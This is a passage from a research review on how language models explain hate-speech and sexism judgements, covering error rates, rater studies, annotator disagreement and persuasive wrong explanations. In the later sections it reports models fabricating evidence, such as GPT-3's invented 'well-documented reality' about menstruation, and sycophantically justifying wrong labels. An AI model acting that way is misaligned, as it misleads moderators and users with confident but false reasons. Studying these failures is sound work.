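The papers' labels match the three types only roughly. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give hallucination as an example of a logical error but also list it separately, so their first and last categories overlap. "Soundness" is about whether the reasoning seems valid, but reasoning that seems valid can start from a false premise. Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the meme supports everything in the explanation, which is groundedness and has nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. Some labels fit none of the three types, since an explanation can be wordy or repetitive and still be true and complete.

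The error shares from the survey by Di Bonaventura and colleagues are especially easy to misread. They are shares of the 15 participants, who each named the error they had noticed most often, so each person accounts for 6.67 percent:

| Most frequent error | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Logical errors | 26.67% | 4 |
| Vagueness | 20.00% | 3 |
| Cultural bias | 13.33% | 2 |
| Hallucination | 13.33% | 2 |
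| Irrelevant information | 13.33% | 2 |
| Other | 6.67% | 1 |

That makes 14 people, so one presumably gave no answer. The 13.33 percent for hallucination means that two people noticed invented content more often than any other error, not that 13 percent of the explanations contained any. The real rate could be far higher, since an explanation can contain both an invented detail and a more obvious contradiction, and participants might remember only the contradiction.

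This survey's best-known result is that participants thought less of model explanations after reading them. Beforehand, they rated how useful and trustworthy a system that explained its classifications would be, compared with one that only classified. They then had an hour to work through as many as they could of 70 posts with model explanations, and gave both ratings again. More than half had expected explanations to be "highly useful", the top rating. Afterwards, the most common rating was the second worst, chosen by 40 to 50 percent. The paper reports average falls of 47.78 percent for usefulness and 64.32 percent for trustworthiness.

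Ratings clearly fell, but the 64.32 percent fall in trustworthiness is hard to reconcile with the participants' scores. The most common trustworthiness ratings had been 4 and 3 out of 5. Even from an average of 4, a fall that large would leave an average of 1.43, which would require more than half of the participants to choose the lowest rating. Only a little over 30 percent did. The main text doesn't explain the calculation, which may use a scale that starts at zero. The study also had no comparison group, and the explanations came from a random mix of small or early models, so the falls depend heavily on how much the participants had expected.

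The 38.55 percent of reference explanations that participants did not rate as good can't be a share of the 70 posts, because the closest possible share, 27 of 70, is 38.57 percent. It is more likely a share of individual judgements, with several people judging some of the posts (32 of 83 would fit). Participants rated the models' explanations only if they had accepted the reference, so these ratings leave out the posts that people had failed to explain well, which may also have been the hardest ones.

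### False explanations

*Explain the Flag* gives the most useful figures on false explanations, because it reports both how often a system flagged posts wrongly and how people rated its explanations. The system has two parts. The first searches a post for terms from a vocabulary of derogatory words. The researchers compiled this vocabulary from Wiktionary, and it has 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes a term's offensive and harmless uses. "Bitch", for instance, can be an insult to a woman or the word for a female dog. If the search finds a listed term, a language model reads the entry and decides whether the post uses the term hatefully.

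In the second part, a model classifies whether the post attacks people because of their gender, race, religion or another characteristic, without using a vocabulary. The system flags a post if either part flags it. If both do, a model merges their explanations into one.

Eighteen volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety labelled 1,600 tweets, with three people judging each tweet. They also rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they reflected why the text was hateful. The researchers ran the system with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and with small models based on Llama. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tweets that most of their annotators also considered hateful.

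| Language | Model | Precision | Wrong flags per 100 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.92 | 8 | 4.24 |
| English | Llama-based | 0.82 | 18 | 3.92 |
| French | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 | 4 | 4.45 |
| French | Llama-based | 0.92 | 8 | 4.40 |
| Greek | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.75 | 25 | 3.35 |
| Greek | Llama-based | 0.82 | 18 | 3.19 |

The number of wrong flags per 100 flagged posts is a rough minimum for the number of false explanations. The true number is higher if some explanations of correctly flagged posts name the wrong group or the wrong reason. The minimum also depends on how disputed tweets are treated. Counting them all as harmless lowers Claude's precision in English from 0.92 to 0.47, while excluding them raises it to 0.97. The share of explanations that defend a wrong verdict could therefore be as low as 3 percent or as high as 53 percent.

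The researchers suggest that wrong flags contributed to the low ratings in Greek, but that can only be part of the reason. The Llama-based systems had a precision of 0.82 in both languages, yet their average ratings were 3.92 in English and 3.19 in Greek. The researchers used a different Llama-based model for Greek, and probably different raters, and either could have affected the ratings. The models may also write worse explanations in Greek.

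A model can have a high average rating and still give some very poor explanations. Claude's ratings in English averaged 4.24 on a five-point scale, with a large standard deviation of 1.27. If the ratings were whole numbers, at least 8 percent of them must have been 1 or 2. In French the standard deviation was 0.67, and nearly all the ratings could have been 4 or 5.

Annotators who gave an explanation a low score could also label what was wrong with it. The appendix reports these labels as percentages, and more than half were "irrelevant information". The smallest total that fits the percentages is 276 labels, which would include only two "incorrect details" labels and three "too vague" labels, all of them for Greek.

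A quarter of Claude's flags in Greek were wrong, and the explanations of those flags must have given a false reason for calling the tweet hateful, so it would be wrong to conclude that false explanations were rare. Annotators who considered a tweet harmless may reasonably have seen the whole explanation as irrelevant, since no single detail was the problem. To count false explanations, researchers would need to ask directly whether the stated target and reason are right.

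For sexist videos, the equivalent minimum is about 15 percent. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts differed from the annotators' on 14 percent of the videos from TikTok and BitChute and 16 percent of those from YouTube. This figure includes sexist videos that Claude missed, because an explanation of why a sexist video is harmless is also false.

Memes add another source of error, because a model can misread the picture. Zhou and colleagues had two people rate explanations by eight open models on a scale from 0 to 4. Most models scored lowest on correctness, which measures how well an explanation conveys what the person who posted the meme intended. Three models (Aya Vision 8B and 32B, and Gemma 3 4B) scored below 2, so the raters tended to disagree with their interpretations. In one meme, a finger lifts a cat's nose so that its mouth opens as if to form the letter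 A. Aya Vision 32B misread the finger as a sign for the cat to be quiet, and gave an explanation that was logical given that mistake.

Similar mistakes can completely change the explanation of a hateful meme. *Read as You See* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that did not recognise Anne Frank and so missed the connection between the ash in the meme and its caption. The dataset labels another meme as harmful towards President Biden, but a model identified the target as the LGBTQ+ community and judged the meme harmless. The study used different guidelines for each type of target, so the mistake about the target led the model to apply the wrong ones.

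### Insufficient explanations

An explanation can support a model's verdict but do little to help people understand it. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), crowdworkers familiar with memes judged two versions of a model trained to detect hateful memes. The reasoning supported the verdict in 96 percent of cases for one version and 100 percent for the other. But the reasoning averaged only 1.6 and 2.2 out of 4 for how much it helped people understand why a meme was hateful or harmless.

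Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all eight models, whose explanations scored higher for consistency with the model's own label than for relevance (identifying the features that justify the label). Explanations often agreed that a meme was sarcastic without identifying its target. A similar explanation of hateful content would leave out the targeted group.

The prompt can also affect how much an explanation leaves out. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 only for the context of a tweet, many answers only summarised it. Raters scored these answers for informativeness, giving an average of 2.93 out of 5 when the tweet was not hateful and 1.95 when it was. When the prompt told GPT-3 to explain why a hateful tweet was hateful, the average was 3.75.

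*Explain the Flag* used a far more detailed prompt. In the part without a vocabulary, the model had to state which elements influenced its decision and which characteristics the text targeted, and to quote the text where necessary. This may be why annotators almost never complained of vagueness. They mostly complained about irrelevant information and excessive length, so the detailed instructions may have replaced one problem with another. The new problem is probably less serious for moderators, because skipping unnecessary text is easier than working out what a vague explanation left out.

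Models seem to find it harder to explain why a post is harmful than to identify its target. In *HateMirage*, a dataset of hate built on false claims, GPT-4 did worst at explaining the wider consequences, even with background information retrieved for each post. Two annotators rated its explanations for 100 posts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations of sexist videos may have been slightly less informative than those of human experts, but the three raters in *Beyond Binary Classification* didn't agree on this. One gave the human explanations an average of 3.94 for informativeness and Claude's 3.40, a difference just short of statistical significance. Another also rated the human explanations higher, at 4.09 to 3.89, while the third rated Claude's higher, at 4.03 to 3.89.

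### Fabricated explanations

GPT-3 invented a Twitter controversy in its answer about a tweet beginning "maybe ban the nazis". The answer received 4.0 out of 5 for informativeness and 3.7 for soundness. It probably scored this well because Wang and colleagues counted background and additional context as informative, and a reader can't tell that the background is invented.

GPT-3 also wrote a step-by-step explanation of why the same tweet was not hateful, which kept close to the tweet's words. It received 4.3 and 4.0. With three raters, a difference of 0.3 means that one person gave one more point. The raters therefore scored an explanation they could check against the tweet almost the same as one they couldn't.

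This single example was chosen for illustration and scored well above the average for answers about context. It doesn't show how often GPT-3 fabricated anything, because Wang and colleagues did not count invented claims.

The blind ratings in *Beyond Binary Classification* are the best evidence on groundedness. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if an expert had no systematic preference.

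| Rater | Human explanations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 4.34 | 4.34 | 1.00 |
| Expert 2 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 1.00 |
| Expert 3 | 4.17 | 3.91 | 0.11 |

Claude did about as well as people who had watched the videos closely and had experience annotating sexism. This is impressive, especially since 51 of the 100 videos contained irony or humour. But the comparison is between averages, so we can learn little from it about serious errors.

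Expert 1, for example, gave Claude's 35 explanations an average rating of 4.34 and a median of 5, which amounts to 152 points out of a possible 175. The 23 lost points could reflect minor flaws, with 11 explanations rated 4 and six rated 3. They could equally reflect six explanations that the expert considered almost entirely unsupported, with five rated 1 and one rated 2. In the second case, 17 percent of the explanations would have a serious problem with groundedness, but the average and median would be the same.

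The sample is also too small to rule out occasional fabrication. Even if an expert had found no fabrications among 35 explanations, the true rate could be as high as 8 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, a platform that explains 10,000 decisions a day would give 800 fabricated explanations a day.

The experts may not have rated groundedness only by whether the video supported the claims. For the video about supposed male privileges, one rater gave the human explanation 2 for groundedness and Claude's 4, although the human explanation was easier to verify and Claude's was more general. The same rater also scored Claude's explanation higher for relevance and informativeness, 5 to 3 on both, so its groundedness score may partly reflect a better overall impression.

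Explanations can contain less fabrication without being better overall. In a comparison by *Zhou and colleagues*, raters found less made-up content in explanations by Qwen2.5-VL 72B than in those by the smaller 32B version, but they rated the larger model about equal or slightly worse on every other criterion, including correctness. The larger model may have kept closer to what the memes showed without interpreting their point any better.

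Even large expert evaluations can miss invented background information if the experts aren't asked to check for it. The experts who evaluated GPT-4o's explanations for *HateXScore* checked only the quotations and the groups named, so an explanation with a correct quotation and the right group could pass even if it included an invented news story.

### Training and background knowledge

If models fail because they lack background knowledge, supplying it should improve their explanations. *Di Bonaventura and colleagues* tested this by giving models an instruction alone, an instruction with three worked examples, or an instruction with facts about the people, places and things mentioned in the post. The facts came from Wikidata, from a knowledge base of hate speech terms called KnowledJe, and from ConceptNet, which covers everyday knowledge. They also trained Llama 2 on the task, with and without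 these facts.

Llama 2 trained with the additional facts scored highest in both the participants' ratings and the automatic measures. Some of this gain may have come from format, because participants compared the explanations with stock sentences and a trained model learns to produce the expected sentence. The result therefore doesn't establish that the trained model understood the posts better.

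*Xu and colleagues* provide stronger evidence from hateful memes. For each meme in their training set, one model wrote one or two search queries for Wikipedia. Another model used the results to explain what the text and image each conveyed and how they worked together. Both models also received the correct label and the target. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model from early 2025, first on these explanations and then to give only a verdict. Finally, they trained it further on memes where its verdict was uncertain.

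| Version of the model | Accuracy | Readability | Informativeness | Soundness | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 4.47 | 2.35 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| After training on background | 74.7% | 4.75 | 3.74 | 3.51 | 3.82 |
| After all training | 83.5% | 4.79 | 3.94 | 3.67 | 4.06 |

The original model wrote very readable explanations that were mostly unsound. A reader who judged them by their style would have had no warning.

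The background knowledge probably accounts for most of the improvement in the explanations. More correct verdicts could also have improved them, since a correct verdict is easier to justify, but if that were the main reason, soundness should have risen much more in the later steps of training. The table shows that accuracy rose by 11.3 percentage points in the first step and 8.8 points in the rest, while soundness rose by 1.37 and then by only 0.16. Training on any well-written explanations might have had some of the same effect as the background knowledge.

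*Explain the Flag* doesn't show whether its vocabularies help in the same way. The paper describes its system's explanations as high-quality and the system as better than a model alone, but it compares the two only on detection. It reports no ratings of explanations written without the vocabularies.

The detection results give little reason to expect that adding the vocabularies reduced false explanations. The vocabularies helped Claude find more hateful tweets, raising the share it found in English from 76 to 89 percent. But precision hardly changed, going from 0.93 to 0.92 in English and from 0.76 to 0.75 in Greek, and staying at 0.96 in French. About the same share of the system's explanations therefore defended wrong flags. The vocabularies may still have made explanations of rare slurs more accurate, which would be easy to test by showing annotators explanations written with and without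 them.

### Why the results differ

Participants in one survey lost much of their trust in explanations, while experts in another study rated Claude's explanations about as highly as human ones. Differences between the models explain much of this gap. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used three small models and a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far more capable, so its good ratings don't contradict the earlier models' poor results.

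The results also depend on the raters. The 15 AI researchers rated their own expertise in abusive language at 2.47 out of 5 on average, and their agreement was only fair (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38). The raters of the sexist videos were experienced annotators who received the correct labels. Knowing the label makes it easier to recognise a wrong explanation, but it may also make raters more generous to an explanation that supports that label.

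*Xu and colleagues* show how much a score can depend on the rater. They had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 rate the same explanations as the students. For soundness, the original Qwen model's explanations received an average of 2.83 from GPT-4o mini, 1.98 from GPT-5 and 2.14 from the students. Using only GPT-4o mini would have made the model look noticeably better.

Studies also differ in how often the model's verdict was right. Claude's flags in French were correct 96 percent of the time, so nearly all its explanations had a real fault to describe. The original Qwen model misclassified more than a third of the memes. A fair comparison of two models would require separate ratings for correct and incorrect verdicts, which none of these studies reports.

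A search found no human ratings of explanations by models released in 2026. The papers from 2026 tested older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The closest result for more recent models comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, in which models often gave false reasons for missing hateful statements about women. Its percentages cover only the missed statements, so they are not error rates for all explanations.

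None of these studies gives a separate error rate for explanations of racist content either. *Explain the Flag* covers race and ethnicity but reports its ratings only by language, and Xu and colleagues report theirs for hateful memes of all kinds. There is reason to expect error rates to differ between groups, because the Greek vocabulary in *Explain the Flag* has 12 entries related to race and 61 related to gender, while the English one has 842 related to race. The system therefore had far fewer entries to use when it explained a racist slur in Greek, but the published averages can't show whether those explanations were worse.

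## Implicit remarks, irony and disagreement among annotators

An implicit remark gives a model much less of the information it needs for an explanation than a slur does, because a slur usually shows who is under attack. With an implicit remark, the model has to infer the stereotype, decide whether the speaker endorses it, and recognise any people or events it refers to. A mistake in any of these can make the whole explanation false.

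Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, measured how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, correctly stated what misogynistic posts imply. The Italian posts were Facebook comments on news articles, and the prompt included the headline. The English posts came from *Social Bias Frames* and *Latent Hatred*. Two of the researchers scored 100 explanations in each language. An explanation got 2 if it identified the implied assumption with clear support, 1 if it captured only part of the meaning, and 0 if it was unsupported, contradicted the post or invented content.

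The average was 0.59 for Italian and 1.35 for English. Only one set of counts fits these averages and the published standard deviations:

| Posts | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 113 (56.5%) | 56 | 31 |
| English | 37 (18.5%) | 57 | 106 |

So more than half of the Italian scores were zero. This is one of the few usable estimates of how often explanations of implicit content are false or fabricated, but it applies to only one small model. It also doesn't show that the model is worse at Italian, because many of the English posts contained slurs or were jokes with an obvious target. The lower ratings for Greek in *Explain the Flag* are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

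The researchers then added background to the prompt from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary or two books on misogyny. The books helped most with the Italian comments and made almost no difference in English. For the 87 Italian comments with a matching passage, zeros fell to 38 percent of scores.

Background information helps only if it is relevant and the model uses it properly. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a program that looks up names retrieved the card-game definition of "trump" for a post about Donald Trump seeking visas for foreign workers. In one of the English posts that Crescenzi and colleagues tested, an incel (a man who blames women for his lack of a partner) mocks a woman for thinking that women can be "fa", or forever alone. The dictionary correctly explained the insulting word for the woman, but the model's explanation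 was still about promiscuity and missed the joke, which depends on the incel belief that any woman can find a partner.

### Irony, self-mockery, reclaimed words and quotation

Irony accounts for 12.6 percent of the implicit tweets in *Latent Hatred*. It is difficult because the literal meaning can be the opposite of what the speaker means. One of the Italian comments consists only of the words "the female superiority". Without background, Llama 3.1 explained it as a claim that women have greater awareness and autonomy than their parents. When given a passage from one of the books, the model correctly explained that the commenter was dismissing the idea.

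Friendly words can also hide an allusion to violence. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes a post in which words such as "enjoy" and "facilities" led a model to interpret the situation as harmless and miss a reference to the persecution of a minority. An explanation based on that interpretation could quote the post accurately and still get its meaning wrong.

Self-deprecating humour is hard to judge because the speaker belongs to the group the joke targets. A woman who posts a photo of her badly parked car with the caption "women drivers!" is mocking herself, but the joke still relies on the stereotype that women drive badly. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (Aoyagui, Stemmler et al., 2025), a study of subtle sexism, one participant defended a remark as self-deprecating humour that was "not aimed at women". That may fairly describe the speaker's intention, but it does not settle whether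 the joke demeans women. A good explanation of the caption would mention both the self-mockery and the stereotype.

Reclaimed words are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. For example, "Happy birthday to my favourite bitch" can be a warm message between two women. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 300 posts containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the majority of these annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system did worse than chance, and the best reached only 0.04.

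Part of the gap may arise because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the paper mentions no such assumption in its description of the models' prompts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which introduced these posts, reports that models tend to treat authors as outsiders, and that the mismatch is largest for the slur against Black people.

The models' reasons did little to reveal these errors. Reasons from different models were very similar in wording and meaning (an average BERTScore of about 0.91), even though their verdicts often differed. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models repeated the definitions. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive word in their reasons for calling the slur against Black people derogatory. The definitions made GPT-4o's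 verdicts more accurate but Llama's less accurate. A model can therefore cite the right criterion in its explanation without applying it correctly.

Quoted speech causes a similar problem. Someone who writes "My boss told me women can't do maths, so I quit" repeats a sexist claim in order to reject it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models confused using harmful words with mentioning them, and so flagged replies that opposed hate. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced these errors. An explanation that attributed the boss's opinion to the writer would name the right stereotype and target group but the wrong speaker.

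### Human and model arguments about subtle sexism

Aoyagui and colleagues compared how people and models argue about remarks whose sexism is debatable. They collected 101 scenarios from Reddit, Twitter and the Everyday Sexism website with searches such as "is this sexist?" In an online survey, 104 people in the United States each judged five or six scenarios and gave reasons. GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each scenario three times. The researchers removed answers without a verdict or a reason, including 209 of the 516 human answers. They coded each remaining answer for its verdict and for whether it considered the effect on the victim.

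| Source | Sexist | Not sexist | Depends, or no verdict | Considers the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53% | 38% | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-3 | 36% | 49% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 9% | 38% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 9% | 28% | 95% |

The later models discussed the victim far more often than people did, so their answers were more likely to address the reason for harm. They were also much less likely to call a remark harmless. The study does not treat either people's or models' answers as correct and did not check whether the reasons were true, so these figures do not measure accuracy.

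In one scenario, people explain any complaint or bad mood from a woman by saying that "she must just be on her period". GPT-3 answered that this was not sexist and called the remark "a common and acceptable explanation of female behavior" and a "well-documented reality" in sociology and psychology. GPT-3's explanation is both false and fabricated, because no research shows that menstruation explains every complaint a woman makes, and the evidence it appeals to doesn't exist.

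GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both classified the remark as sexist. Their explanation was that it attributes women's feelings to hormones and so dismisses legitimate complaints. This is better than the printed human answer, which identifies the assumption that hormones profoundly affect women but does not mention that the remark lets people ignore women's complaints.

Llama 3.1 also called the remark sexist and gave five numbered reasons. The first two cover the stereotype and the dismissal. The fifth is that the remark implies women should "tough it out", which nothing in it suggests. Here the longer answer gave the model more opportunities to add an unsupported claim.

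Many of the later models' other answers were "it depends." Such an answer can be useful if it identifies what the verdict depends on. GPT-4, for example, explained that the word "hysterical" has a sexist history and becomes sexist when people use it to belittle women's emotions. But some of the variation came from the models themselves. GPT-4 gave the same kind of verdict all three times for only 58 percent of scenarios, so for the other 42 percent, a user could have received a different verdict by asking again.

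### Accurate scores with flawed reasons

A model can judge implicit sexism much as people do and still explain it badly. Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of Bias*, had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 sentences with varying amounts of gender bias. Twenty annotators, all from India, saw four sentences at a time and chose the most and least biased. A sentence's score was

(times chosen as most biased − times chosen as least biased) / times shown

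which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A sentence shown 20 times, and chosen eight times as most biased and three times as least biased, gets (8 − 3) / 20 = 0.25, or about 0.63 after rescaling. The method was reliable: when the researchers repeatedly split the annotations in half, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.86.

GPT-4 saw eight scored examples and then scored the sentences itself. Its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ones. The researchers then asked it to justify its scores for 60 sentences, and concluded that its reasons were often flawed, especially when the bias was not explicit. They did not report how many were flawed, but they printed several examples:

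| Sentence (shortened) | Human score | GPT-4 score | Problem with GPT-4's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| I tell my sister my secrets because she is my best friend | 0.02 | 0.10 | Treats what the speaker says about her as an assumption |
| The trip took long because she took forever to get ready | 0.61 | 0.25 | Misses the stereotype about women getting ready |
| His room looked boring, as if he had no interest in style | 0.10 | 0.38 | Calls the bias very low, despite a higher score than for the trip |
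| Grandfather told the boys that boys don't cry | 0.65 | 0.82 | None: names the stereotype and its harm |

GPT-4 did best on the last sentence, which states the stereotype outright. Its explanation of the sentence about the trip is insufficient because it mentions the blame placed on a woman but omits the implied statement, a familiar complaint about women in general.

Later results are better for larger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, received good ratings in *Beyond Binary Classification*, where about half of the videos contained irony or humour. Smaller models still have serious difficulty, as the Italian scores for Llama 3.1 8B show.

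### When annotators disagree

All these comparisons need a human standard, and people often disagree about what it should be for implicit content. *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the three annotators of a sexist comment in EDOS disagreed. The table covers the comments in the animosity category.

| Type of animosity | Comments | At least one annotator disagreed |
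|---|---|---|
| Casual slurs and insults | 910 | 30.5% |
| Condescending explanations or advice | 68 | 55.9% |
| Gender stereotypes and supposed natural differences | 596 | 61.7% |
| Backhanded compliments | 91 | 72.5% |
| All animosity | 1,665 | 45.1% |

Annotators disagreed least often about comments that contained a slur or insult and most often about comments that sounded like praise, although the figure for backhanded compliments is based on only 91 comments.

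A post from *HateXplain* shows how a majority label can hide a reasonable reading. The post describes people who support illegal immigration and "islamic culture refugees" as idiot liberal progressives and globalists. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and one labelled it offensive, so the majority label is hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen et al., 2026) prints the words each annotator marked. All three marked "immigration" and "islamic", but only the one who chose "offensive" marked "idiot".

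The annotators did not give their reasons, but two explanations fit their labels. One is that the post is hateful because it presents Muslim refugees as people whom only a fool would welcome. The other is that it is offensive but not hateful, because it calls liberals idiots for their politics. The second explanation is closer to the literal meaning of the sentence, but an evaluation based on the majority label would count it as false.

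Including or excluding disputed posts can greatly change an error rate, as with the wrong flags in *Explain the Flag*. Suppose a model explains 100 animosity comments, 45 of them disputed, and argues that 20 are harmless. If 15 of those 20 are disputed, the same explanations give a false explanation rate of 20 percent when every comment counts, but 9 percent (5 of 55) when only the undisputed ones do.

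However, an explanation isn't true just because one annotator agrees with it. Some participants in the study by Aoyagui and colleagues argued, as GPT-3 did, that a remark can't be sexist if it is true. An evaluation that accepted any human opinion would also have to accept GPT-3's invented science. It would be better to record separately whether the explanation is right about the wording, the target and the facts, and how many annotators share its verdict.

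### Scoring against the spread of answers

Muscato and colleagues tested models against the full range of annotators' answers. They used small models based on BERT that mark words instead of writing explanations, so their results apply to free-text explanations only by analogy. They trained some models on the majority label and the words most annotators had marked, and others on the proportion of annotators who chose each label and the proportion who marked each word.

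To compare a model's probabilities *p* with the annotators' proportions *q*, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The sums run over the possible labels. With this logarithm, the result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On *HateXplain*, one model had a divergence of 0.180 after training on majority labels and 0.118 after training on proportions. Its accuracy against the majority label, the usual standard, fell only slightly, from 0.696 to 0.687.

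The post about refugees also shows a weakness of this measure: it can give a better score to a model that reflects disagreement among annotators, even if the model gets the majority label wrong. One third of the annotators labeled the post offensive and two thirds labeled it hate speech. The model trained on proportions assigned 0.7 to offensive and 0.3 to hate speech, nearly the reverse, yet its divergence is about 0.10. A model that was certain of the majority label would have a worse divergence of 0.19.

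The model trained on proportions marked every word that any of the three annotators had marked, while the one trained on majorities marked the same words as one annotator. Marking more words preserves more of the disagreement, but readers can't tell from the marked words that the annotators may have seen different targets. Explaining that would require sentences, and a test of free-text explanations would need to check whether they include each reading and the reason for it.

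### Who the annotators are

If disagreement follows people's backgrounds, the majority label depends on whom the researchers recruited. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines this with 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. The study uses a statistical model to separate the influence of the tweet, the individual annotator and demographic traits.

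Gender and age had no significant effect on whether annotators called a tweet sexist. Annotators who lived in Africa had much lower odds of doing so than those in Europe (odds ratio 0.06). The odds were also lower for Latino annotators than for White ones (0.46), and for people with only a high school education than for those with a bachelor's degree (0.63). Black annotators had higher odds than White ones (5.50), though with weaker statistical support.

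These ratios mean that if a White annotator in Europe had a 50 percent chance of calling a certain tweet sexist, the model would predict an 85 percent chance for a Black annotator in Europe and a 24 percent chance for a Black annotator in Africa. Black annotators therefore don't share a single view that researchers could include in a dataset by recruiting a few of them.

The paper's own figures don't support its main claim that demographic factors explain about 8 percent of the variation in labels. The variance is 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for language, and this type of model has a fixed residual variance of 3.29. The residual share is 3.29 / (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 7.7 percent, so the "8 percent" is variation that the model leaves unexplained. Individual annotators account for about 13 percent, beyond the demographic effects. The tweets account for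 most of the rest, which supports the paper's broader conclusion that content matters most.

Mohammadi and colleagues also told models to answer as a person with a particular gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. This rarely helped. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 0.76 to 0.75 in English and from 0.75 to 0.77 in Spanish, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell in both languages. The test combined the answers by majority vote, so it could have missed a persona that reproduced a minority's view. Still, these results give no reason to trust an explanation more because a model wrote it "as" a member of the target group.

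### Noise or information

One view is that disagreement is mostly noise that researchers should average out. Annotators get tired, misread posts and interpret instructions differently. Crescenzi and colleagues initially agreed only weakly on which explanation they preferred (a kappa of 0.33 for English and 0.29 for Italian). After they clarified the guidelines, then discussed and re-rated the disputed cases, agreement reached 0.70 for English and 0.93 for Italian. Much of the disagreement evidently came from unclear instructions, although discussion can also lead people to give up a reasonable opinion. Moderators also have a practical reason to prefer a single answer, since they must either remove a post or leave it up.

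The other view is that explanations should convey disagreement because it is informative. Muscato and colleagues argue that a single majority view can silence the people best able to recognise subtle harm. For example, outsiders could easily outvote the community that uses a reclaimed word. The EDOS figures also suggest that carelessness does not explain all disagreement. Careless mistakes should affect every kind of comment, but disagreement was more than twice as common for backhanded compliments as for casual slurs and insults.

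Both views are partly right, and Muscato and colleagues accept that some variation comes from errors and unreliable annotators. A sensible test is whether people still disagree after reading the post carefully and agreeing on the definitions. If they do, a verdict with a single reason leaves out something the reader needs to know. But asking a model to invent a second opinion is a poor solution because models can argue either side of a sexist remark. The alternative reading should come from real annotators or from a specific uncertainty about the post.

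A suitable explanation of the EDOS comment that women are "delicate flowers who need to be cherished" might be, "The comment implies that women are frail and need protection. Some readers will take it as affectionate, but even as a compliment it treats weakness as part of being a woman." In the birthday message, it is unclear who is speaking, so the explanation should be that the word is probably affectionate between friends and would be an insult from a hostile stranger.

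## Explanations that argue for a wrong label and persuade readers

When a model wrongly labels a post hateful, it often justifies the label as fluently as it would a correct one. Experiments with GPT-3 and ChatGPT suggest that such one-sided explanations can change how hateful a post seems to readers.

### How a label becomes an argument

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and everything already in the conversation influences the next piece. If the prompt is "explain why this tweet is hateful", the verdict is fixed and the model only has to find support for it. The yes-or-no prompt that Huang and colleagues used for the tweet about Identity Evropa has a similar effect. The model chooses the verdict but gives it first, and a reason for "no" would be an odd continuation of an answer that begins with "yes".

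Models argue for wrong labels dependably enough that the behaviour can be used in training. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) had two small models explain posts from *HateXplain*, once for the correct label and once for each of the two wrong ones. They then trained the models to prefer the explanations for correct labels, which generally improved the models' detection of hate speech. They say the method exploits the models' "sycophantic tendency", or readiness to go along with what a user tells them.

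*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that judge summaries. When the researchers changed the labels shown to the models, the models often wrote explanations that fit the changed labels. Prompts that required structured reasoning steps reduced the problem. The study covered only summaries and reported no confidence intervals, so we can't use it to estimate how often the same thing happens with hate speech.

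An explanation may read well even when the label it defends is wrong. In *Explain the Flag*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often flagged Greek posts wrongly, but its Greek explanations still averaged 4.12 out of 5 for fluency, well above their rating for content. The researchers noticed that explanations of misclassified posts tended to include extra information to justify the decision. A reader could easily mistake this for thoroughness.

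### Eight models on both sides of the same comment

Guo and colleagues asked models to argue both for and against the label "sexist". They used 2,140 implicitly sexist comments from EDOS, many of which the original annotators had disagreed about. After trying 14 models on a small sample, they kept eight that wrote fluent and relevant arguments, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They report that Claude 2 declined to defend sexist comments.

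The eight models had to argue that each comment was sexist and then that it was not. GPT-3.5's prompt called for one persuasive sentence and specified how it should begin. The arguments had to draw on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to six values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

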